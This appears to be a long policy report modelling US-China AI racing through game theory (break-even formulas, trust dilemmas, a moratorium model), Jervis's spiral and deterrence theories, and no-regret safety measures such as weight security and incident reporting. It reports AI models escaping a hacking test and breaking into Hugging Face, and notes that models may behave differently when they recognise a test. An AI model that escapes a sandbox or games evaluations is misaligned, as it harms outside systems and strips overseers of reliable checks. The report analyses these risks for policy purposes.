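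If a sincere China would carry on with probability 0.3 and a rival with probability 0.9, and D, L and s return to their starting values, the expected loss from holding back is 15 with a sincere China and 45 with a rival. The expected loss from racing is 100r in both cases. The United States should therefore race if r is below 0.15 and hold back if r is above 0.45, whatever China's intentions. Between those values, the choice depends on how likely China is to be sincere. At r = 0.3, for instance, an official who thinks China is 40 percent likely to be sincere should race, and one who thinks it is 60 percent likely should hold back.

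China's seriousness could also affect s, because a government that feared a catastrophe would probably take more care even if it carried on. If s were 0.05 for a sincere China and 0.15 for a rival, the range of r in which China's intentions mattered would widen slightly, to between 0.135 and 0.495.

Two people who agree completely about China can therefore still disagree about racing because they have different estimates of r, the danger from AI. They can also both support racing for opposite reasons, if one thinks AI is fairly safe and the other thinks it is dangerous but that China can't be stopped. Knowing whether Xi Jinping is sincere would settle the policy for them only if their estimates of r fell in the middle range.

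The formula assigns no loss to a joint halt, although both countries would give up medical and economic benefits for as long as it lasted. It includes only two choices, so the United States can't hold back on condition that China does. It also assumes that American conduct has no effect on q, but threats or restraint could change what China does. Most importantly, it assumes that racing always avoids L.

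### Would racing prevent the loss?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants for most of its argument that AGI could bring a decisive advantage, but questions how large a lead that would take. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. Earlier general-purpose technologies did not quickly bring military dominance, and even a brilliant AI system would need factories to produce enough drones to win a war.

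A country that is behind can also act to close the gap. It can train its models on answers from the leader's models, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that a finished model runs on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reached level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A country about to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb a data center.

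Katzke and Futerman argue that these possibilities create a dilemma for supporters of racing. If China can spy on an American superintelligence project, it can keep up. If it can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished, because superintelligence could make its nuclear deterrent useless. They see only three ways out of the dilemma. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. The United States might hide the project, but one that large would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

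This dilemma is strongest against people who share Aschenbrenner's assumptions. China's leaders have mostly treated AI as a boost to manufacturing, and a government would hardly risk nuclear war to stop a technology it saw mainly in that way. The dilemma also applies less to Anthropic's paper, because the paper rejects the idea of a finish line and predicts a continuing contest for advantage. A continuing contest makes an attack less likely, but it also weakens the fourth premise. If China could take the lead for a few years without winning permanently, L would be smaller. Reducing L from 40 to 10 in the starting example raises the break-even value from 0.2 to 0.5.

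The formula can allow for a race that fails. Suppose China would race whenever the United States did, and that the United States would lose with chance k. Racing would then cost rD + kL, and it would be the better policy only when

q > (rD + kL) / (L + sD)

With the starting values, the break-even value is 0.4 if the chance of losing is 25 percent and 0.6 if it is 50 percent. An official may support racing because China is close behind, but a smaller lead also makes racing less likely to succeed.

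### When both countries would rather stop

So far, this report has treated China as a source of risk with a fixed chance of carrying on. But China is also trying to predict what the United States will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can represent this. The table shows one country's payoff for each outcome in three versions of the game.

| Outcome | Race view | Race view with higher risks | Trust dilemma |
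|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The other country races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows how supporters of racing see the situation, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Yet both do better if neither races than if both do. If this is the right game, the United States can decide to race without knowing what China intends.

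The second column gives their revised payoffs, which count the dangers of a race. They list five, including takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, and a war to stop a competitor from getting AGI first. Solving alignment would remove only the first. They also argue that racing weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a country unwilling to stop.

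When both countries race, these dangers lower the payoff from 2 to 1. That makes an agreement more valuable, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 1 is better than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the numbers show only the order of the outcomes. They accept that racing may be justified if the other country is certain to race. Their case against racing depends on their claims that such certainty is implausible and that the United States can influence China's choice through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. A reader who rejected both claims could accept everything they say about the dangers and still support racing.

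Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the game is a trust dilemma (third column), in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because racing could still end in war, loss of control or the collapse of American democracy under whoever commanded the superintelligence. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

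With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Equivalently, it should race only if q, the chance that China carries on, is above about 89 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which they chose as an illustration. If that payoff were 3, the chance that China holds back would have to be above 50 percent.

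In a trust dilemma, a China sincerely worried about catastrophic risk might still race out of fear. It would prefer that nobody raced, but it would continue if it expected the United States to continue, and American officials have repeatedly and publicly given it reasons to expect that. Racing would therefore be poor evidence that either country was indifferent to risk. This partly supports the second premise, since even a worried China might not slow down. It also means that Washington could make the premise true by acting on it.

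### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would be in a country's own interest to pause. In its model, two countries each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause temporarily and make development as safe as possible, and one eventually gets there first. The model assumes a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused. The 15 percent figure is based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

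A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where W measures how much of the benefit goes to the winner. A country's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whether it raced while the other paused, and how uncertain the technology is.

Suppose two countries are exactly level, W = 1 (the loser gets nothing), and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, but its win would carry the 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper's formulas imply that pausing is better here if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C above about 1.6).

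Pausing while the other country races is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9, a much higher threshold. Pausing alone lowers the total chance of a catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12 percent, because the other country will probably win and may cause one. It also leaves the paused country with only an 18 percent chance of winning.

Two evenly matched countries should therefore each race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call these worlds "Preemption" and "Safe Harmony". Between the two values is "Trust", where each country should do what it expects the other to do. As with the break-even formula, beliefs about China matter only in the middle of the range.

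The middle range depends on the other assumptions. Reducing W to 0.7, so that the loser shares some of the benefits, lowers the two values to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead of reducing W lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a country's chance of winning less.

The model can't represent a frightened America facing an indifferent China, or the reverse, which is an important limit when judging policy toward China. Both countries face the same C, and neither has beliefs about how much the other fears a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave such beliefs to future work, along with races that unfold over several rounds or continue after one country has won.

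They also argue that the perceived value of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. Most of this evidence comes from outside China, and the American government has since rejected a slowdown. *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival is more relevant to what Chinese leaders might think, though it is only one article.

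### What a lead could buy

Supporters of racing can reply that a large US lead helps whether or not China takes catastrophic risk seriously. If the United States is well ahead, it can stop and test a dangerous model before China catches up. A China that takes the risk seriously would benefit from the extra care, and one that doesn't would be too far behind to exploit the delay.

Anthropic's paper argues for an American lead by describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, companies on both sides rush out models without proper testing, and governments are afraid to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

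The paper recommends getting that lead mainly by slowing China. The United States would stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic would gain commercially from limits on Chinese competitors, and the newsletter ChinAI attacked the paper as dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. But the paper's proposals do not require American laboratories to speed up, so someone could accept them while rejecting racing at home and supporting the slower pace that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September.

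A lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. Suppose the United States used six months of an 18-month lead this way, and this cut r from 0.1 to 0.05. With the other starting values unchanged, the break-even value would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so the case for getting ahead would be stronger whether or not China takes the risk seriously. Six months of safety work might also achieve more later than now, because researchers would have more capable models to study and to help with the work.

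The administration has shown little sign that it would use a lead this way. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pringle reported that Bessent told the laboratories they "can slow down any time they want to". But a company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its American competitors, so it is hard for the country to use its lead this way without a rule that covers them all. If falling behind is so terrible that the US can't give up even a month of its lead, the third premise fails because of American choices, whatever China does.

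A lead might also help in negotiations. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", in remarks published by Senator Banks's office (2026). He may be right about why China is willing to talk, but agreeing to limits is harder for the country that is behind.

The model from Roussel and colleagues shows why. Suppose one country has a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy, and the other assumptions from the first example still hold. The leader should now pause if C is above about 1.4, even if the other country races. If the leader pauses, the country behind should still race unless C is above about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other country races, even though both consider a catastrophe equally bad. A large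 American lead could therefore make it safer for the United States to hold back but make China less willing to do the same, even if China is sincerely concerned about the risk.

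## Would US pressure restrain China or provoke it?

American officials pressure China by restricting its access to chips, threatening penalties and promising to stay ahead in AI. They hope this will slow Beijing down or make it more willing to accept limits, but the pressure could also frighten Beijing into racing harder. Scholars of war have argued about this problem for decades, mostly with Germany and the Soviet Union in mind, and their two main theories give opposite advice.

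### Opposite theories, opposite mistakes

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out a theory for each answer in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, threats provoke a fearful opponent and worsen the conflict. In the deterrence model, firmness restrains an ambitious opponent and concessions embolden it.

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describe how a conflict can spiral. One country punishes another, expecting better behavior, but the other gets angry or scared and widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first country decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so the recommended policy under this model is conciliation.

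In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when one country makes a concession and the other, believing that its threats produced it, makes new demands. When the country that conceded finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe the warning and may go far enough to start a war. The model implies that a country should not make concessions.

Pressure and concessions can each do harm if Washington misjudges China's motives. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a very large model and Washington responds by cutting off more chips. If Chinese leaders approved the model because they feared American domination, the cutoff confirms their fear, and they may train the next one sooner and in secret. Suppose instead that Washington relaxes its chip controls to calm them. If they are ambitious, they now have better chips and a reason to think that more complaints will bring more concessions. *Cooperation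 Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that Britain made this second mistake in the 1930s. British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

Leaders in a spiral have trouble noticing it because they tend to think their own peaceful aims are obvious. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Bible's line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be a sign of guilt. An official who regards chip controls as purely defensive may read Chinese protests the same way.

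But better understanding would not end every spiral. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* classifies spirals by cause. In one type, a government knows that its security measures threaten the other side and does not want them to, but takes them anyway.

### An opponent that is both ambitious and afraid

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), Charles Glaser argued that both models overlook some types of opponent. The most important is the insecure greedy state, which fears attack and also wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. China's leaders, for example, might want AI to help them dominate Asia and also fear that an American superintelligence would make their nuclear weapons useless.

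| What drives China | Likely effect of pressure | Likely effect of concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | More racing | Less racing |
| Ambition | Less racing | More demands |
| Fear and ambition | Less hope of gain, but more fear | Less fear, but more hope of gain |

In the last row, neither pressure nor concessions clearly helps. Glaser also considers whether the defending country chooses an offensive or a defensive strategy, which suggests that Washington can be firm without threatening China. Guarding American model weights more closely makes theft harder without making China less safe. Threatening to sabotage Chinese data centers might also restrain an ambitious China, but it would alarm a frightened one.

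AI strategists disagree about using threats to restrain rivals. Under a proposal called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), great powers would threaten to attack one another's AI projects to deter any one country from seizing control of superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, instead recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

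The MIT notes list conditions that make concessions more or less dangerous, and their implications for China are mixed. Conceding to a strong state such as China is riskier because it is more likely to credit the concession to its own threats. Conceding to a claim that both sides consider legitimate is safer, but Beijing believes it has a right to buy advanced chips and Washington disagrees.

The most useful test of a concession in AI policy is whether it adds to the other side's power. Conceding chips clearly would, because more computing power would let China attempt things it could not do before, and its aims might grow to match. Dropping talk of dominance or giving advance notice of new controls would add almost nothing to Chinese power. Such gestures might help if China is fearful, and if it is ambitious they would give away little, though they might make the US look weak.

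### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

A country can frighten others without doing anything hostile, because many of the steps it takes to make itself safer make them less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis comments that the problem was the consequences of British policy, whatever Britain wanted.

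The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when others can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis combined these two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
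| **Attack and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors' weapons give warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

Leaders can be wrong about which world they are in. Before 1914, European leaders thought whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they bought arms and planned mobilizations as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

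Frontier AI belongs in the top row for now. A training run for a model that designs medicines looks much like one for a model that designs weapons, and often it is the same run. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argue that civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into both a country's military secrets and its economic ones (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

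It is harder to say whether attack has the advantage. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its computers from networks or change how it delivers its warheads. If he is right, defense keeps its advantage where national survival is at stake. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. An American lead over China would do little to prevent that.

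But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. American promises of "complete dominance" through superintelligence therefore do harm even if they are wrong, because they encourage China to act as if it were in the doubly dangerous world. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greatest danger and that faster, more open development might shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

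Some measures can move AI toward the bottom row. Jervis's example is the submarine-launched nuclear missile, which was of little use against the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. Patching software, guarding model weights and preparing for epidemics are similar because none helps the United States attack China. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware.

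Countries that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what others do. The current argument about superintelligence is much like the earlier one about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program to build the bomb thought the American margin of safety was large enough to do without one. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

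### How much trust does restraint require?

Even two peaceful countries may need a lot of trust before either holds back. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The sincere risk-reducer is trustworthy in this sense and the instrumental rival is not. The table below shows invented payoffs for a trustworthy United States.

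| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Let t be the probability that China is trustworthy, and suppose for now that a trustworthy China holds back and an untrustworthy one races. Holding back is then worth 4t to the United States, and racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t). Holding back is better when

4t > 3t + 2(1 − t), or t > 2/3

So a United States that sincerely prefers mutual restraint should still race unless it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. This threshold is much higher than the 11 percent that follows from Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mainly because they assign a much higher value to mutual restraint.

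Suppose both countries are trustworthy, but each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other is. Each then expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so both race and get 2 instead of the 4 each would have received if both had held back.

More trust might not be enough either, because each country also has to wonder whether the other trusts it. Suppose each thinks the other is 80 percent likely to be trustworthy, but gives a trustworthy rival only an 80 percent chance of daring to hold back. The chance of restraint is then 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), just below the two-thirds needed to avoid a race.

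Racing then damages trust further. If a country is 60 percent confident that its rival is trustworthy, and thinks a trustworthy rival would race half the time and an untrustworthy one always would, seeing the rival race should lower that confidence to about 43 percent (0.3 divided by 0.7). The update is reasonable because an untrustworthy rival is more likely to race, but it moves the country further from the truth if the rival is in fact trustworthy.

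Officials can also overlook the cooperative outcome when they list the possibilities. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

Mistrust is only part of the problem. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. The United States and China may likewise have aims that would conflict even if each understood the other perfectly.

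### How pressure changes the calculation

The same payoffs can show the effect of pressure if they now represent a trustworthy China deciding whether to trust the United States. A penalty of 1 that applies only if China races reduces its payoffs for racing from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1. The level of trust above which China should hold back then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, as supporters of deterrence expect. A penalty of 1 that applies whatever China does leaves the threshold at 2/3, because it reduces the payoffs for racing and holding back equally.

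A large enough penalty could restrain even an instrumental rival. If the rival's payoff were 5 for racing while the United States held back and 4 for mutual restraint, a penalty of 2 for racing would reduce the first payoff to 3. The rival would then do better under mutual restraint, provided that Washington could detect the racing.

But pressure can also change how much China trusts the United States. If China's trust falls from 60 to 30 percent when Washington announces the penalty for racing, China will still race, because 30 percent is below even the lower threshold. The deterrence model mainly describes how pressure changes the threshold, and the spiral model how it changes trust. Both effects can happen at once, and the best policy depends on which is larger.

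The penalty must also be something China wants to avoid. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis recalls Br'er Rabbit, the folktale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, which is where he wants to go. Some Chinese officials may similarly welcome chip controls, which give Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose.

A RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offers another way to see the two effects. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with chance x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. A country's expected gain from accelerating, before counting c, is

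g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If g is smaller than c, it is a trust dilemma, and each does best by matching the other. The study does not calculate a trust threshold, but its payoffs imply that a country should choose the slower pace if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is above g/c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 60, x is 0.25 and c is 25. Then g is 10, and China needs to be 40 percent confident of American restraint. If American threats convince China that the winner will use AGI against the loser, B might fall to 20. That doubles g to 20 and raises the threshold to 80 percent. If chip controls also halved what China could gain by accelerating, the threshold would return to 40 percent. Washington would then have put in a lot of effort and lost a lot of goodwill without lowering the threshold, though China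 would be less able to win a race if one happened.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then punish each other for accelerating, which makes restraint easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and if countries benefit enough from going slowly in the meantime. Punishment works only if countries can detect acceleration, and it deters less as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round for punishment.

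RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. In its simplest game, cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other instead. The competition gets worse when the game adds powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike.

None of this shows whether pressure would restrain China in practice. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and rewards the same way. That assumption rules out the misperceptions that Jervis's two models depend on.

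### What Chinese and American behavior shows so far

Each government describes the other as the problem. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, via ABC News, September 2026) reports that American officials accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the abilities of American models, and that China accused the United States of holding back Chinese firms to build a monopoly. Tsinghua CISS writes that China has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue on AI safety. The spiral model would predict that governments describe themselves this favorably. The MIT notes suggest that schoolbooks and public debate teach people to overlook the harm their own country has done, so foreign complaints look like malice. But a government deliberately exploiting safety talks would describe itself the same way.

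Beijing's reaction to the September essay in which Dario Amodei called for a slowdown is just as hard to interpret. Amodei also said that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he wanted to keep the chip controls. Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Perhaps the controls frightened Beijing too much for it to take the offer of restraint seriously, as the spiral model would suggest. Or perhaps Beijing attacked the whole essay because it wanted the chips but not the slowdown. In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

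China agreed to the AI dialogue later that month while the chip controls were still in place, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, three days after Washington tightened them. These events count against the strongest version of the spiral model, in which any new pressure makes talks impossible. They give only weak support to the deterrence model, because attending a meeting requires no restraint. If the dialogue's November session did not take place, the new controls might be the reason, but so might scheduling problems.

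American beliefs about the technology also affect how much pressure Washington applies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI wanted a more aggressive American response if they expected the first country to reach AGI to gain an advantage. Chinese officials who expect the same might also respond more aggressively, and each side would then see the other's response as hostile.

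Better evidence would come from what China does after American policy changes, compared with what it was already planning.

| Observation | Which model it favors |
|---|---|
| China starts an unplanned training program or cuts off contacts soon after new US pressure | Spiral |
| China delays a training run or admits inspectors after the US eases pressure | Spiral |
| China accepts a limit it had refused after the US threatens a specific penalty | Deterrence |
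| China makes larger demands or breaks an understanding after a US concession | Deterrence |
| China calls export controls containment | Fits both |
| China spends more on its own chips and models | Fits both |
| China joins talks but accepts no limits | Fits both |

Almost all the public evidence so far belongs in the last three rows. China would build its own chips whether it was frightened and wanted to escape American control or ambitious and wanted to win. Chinese planners already wanted self-sufficiency in technology before the current controls, so new spending isn't necessarily a reaction to them.

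Washington rarely changes one policy at a time, so even the first four observations are hard to use. If it offered talks and tightened chip controls in the same week, and China then accepted a limit, supporters of both models could cite the result as evidence. Private fear is even harder to observe from outside, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983.

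## Which US safety measures pay off whatever China intends?

Some safety measures, such as guarding model weights against theft, work even if China does nothing in return, so the United States can take them without guessing how China would respond. Other measures, such as making companies wait before they use a new model to build the next one, seem to have little downside if China is sincere about reducing catastrophic risk but could have a large one if it is a rival.

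### The test

A no-regret measure has to be worth its cost against either kind of China, even if China offers nothing in exchange. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of an American-made catastrophe by x, and a catastrophe would cost D. The measure costs k in money, staff and any help it gives to foreign developers. It also delays American AI by m months, and each month of lost lead costs v. The measure is worthwhile if

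xD > k + mv

Losing some of the US lead over China does more harm if China is a rival. The value of the lead, v, is therefore higher in that case, and a measure that causes delay is harder to justify. If a measure causes no delay, v drops out of the formula, so officials can agree on the measure even if they disagree about the value of the lead.

If D is 100, as before, a measure that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth 1. With k at 0.2 and no delay, it passes the test easily. Now suppose the measure also delays American AI by half a month, and that v is 1 with a sincere China and 3 against a rival (both values are invented). The total cost rises to 0.7 with a sincere China and 1.7 against a rival. The measure then fails the test, because its cost against a rival exceeds its benefit.

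Some measures are attractive even though they wouldn't help the US in every case. A low-regret measure might hurt the US a little in one case but would help it much more in another. A measure depends on China if it helps only when China reciprocates, or if it could do the US great harm when China doesn't.

A measure can also be good for the country and bad for the company that pays for it. Suppose a round of testing costs a laboratory 1 and prevents expected harm of 5, only 0.5 of which would have fallen on the laboratory. The test is worthwhile for the country, but the laboratory has a reason to skip it. The Trump administration has mostly left such choices to the companies. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered that the companies should do so and stop pretending they needed permission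 (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). That answer works only if caution is in each company's own interest.

### Dangers that start at home

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, one of several incidents that year in which American models entered real outside systems. An American company ran the test, so neither a promise from Beijing nor Xi Jinping's views on catastrophic risk would have prevented the break-in or changed the damage.

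The incident is a reason to test models and to do so carefully. Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do at its most dangerous. If the test system has a security hole, the test creates the danger it was meant to measure. Testers therefore need to secure the system as carefully as they would against a human hacker.

One of the two models was also unreleased, so a law that required tests only before public release might have come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes broader rules. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organizations would also test the models. Companies would have to give embedded outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether safety practices worked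 as described.

Anthropic has already tried outside assessment, agreeing in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examine its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A government deciding how urgently to act would want that figure, but a company might prefer not to publish it.

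Testing need not cause much delay if evaluators start on early versions while training continues. But it can also help a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train that ability into a model. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing their results but keeping the test questions secret. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

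Incident reporting is cheaper. A company would tell a government office what its model did, what access it had and what stopped it, and the office would warn other companies with similar setups. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, every laboratory running hacking tests had reason to check that its own tests were isolated.

A warning can produce a quick response. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough to set up an emergency review group.

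Public disclosure of serious incidents, which Amodei wants from companies, also has drawbacks. Zhong Yan used the OpenAI incident to criticize American regulation, and a report about an unrepaired flaw could help attackers find it. Companies could report confidentially first and publish after the repair, which would keep most of the benefit. If China is sincere, it might also share its own reports through the new incident channel, but reporting is worthwhile for the US even if it doesn't.

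### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. A company usually protects the weights with several barriers. It encrypts them, limits the number of people and programs that can read them, requires two people to approve any copy, and restricts how fast data can leave the machines that store them. If the weights fill two terabytes and the company limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who got past every other barrier would still need about 230 days to send them out.

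Securing model weights against theft is worthwhile whether or not China's leaders are sincere about catastrophic risk. A rival China would try to steal the weights, but criminals, other governments, disloyal employees, or a Chinese agency or company acting on its own could steal them too. Security also makes it less risky for the United States to slow down for safety. If it spends three months of its lead on safety work, a thief with the latest model can use that time to pull ahead. Better security carries little risk of provoking escalation, though it would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

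Most AI companies fall well short of level 5 on the security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The reassigned staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, The Straits Times reported. That total doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests that extra staff can find plenty to fix.

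The same example shows that security can draw skilled people away from research progress. Basic protections are worth that loss whether or not China is serious about catastrophic risk. Level 5 is harder to judge, because keeping out the best-resourced state hackers could mean isolating researchers from much of the internet and slowing their work every day. It would be most useful against a rival China, which would also gain the most from slower US research.

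### Defenses that work against any attacker

Defenses against AI-aided attacks work whether the attacker uses an American model, a stolen one or a Chinese one that anyone can download. To defend against cyberattacks, the US can use AI to find flaws in widely used software, repair them, and help hospitals, water companies and other vulnerable organizations install the repairs. To defend against biological misuse, it can check orders for synthetic DNA, monitor wastewater for unfamiliar diseases, store protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. None of these measures requires American AI labs to slow down.

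These measures also address dangers that would remain even if the US led in AI, such as an attack by a small group using an older model from either country. Their main drawbacks are the expense and the risk that tools for finding software flaws will help attackers, so software makers need time to repair a flaw before anyone announces it.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a case for resilience that should appeal to people who see China mainly as a rival. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal cost of using the technology, and argues that a country that limits those costs could gain a decisive advantage over time. Suppose AI adds 3 percentage points a year to the growth of two equal economies, but accidents reduce that by half a point in one and 2 points in the other. With no other growth, the first economy would be about 34 percent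 larger than the second after 20 years. Accidents that cut growth by 2 points a year would be extremely serious, so the size of the advantage depends on how dangerous everyday AI turns out to be.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. But their strategy includes countering an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which China might find more threatening than repaired software or stored masks.

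### Research, expertise and later options

Alignment research lowers the danger from American models however China behaves. Its drawbacks depend partly on who else can use the results. RAND notes that interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. These designs helped developers with less computing power, including Chinese developers who face export controls. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers three risks of joint research: advancing dangerous capabilities, revealing sensitive information and giving a partner opportunities to do harm.

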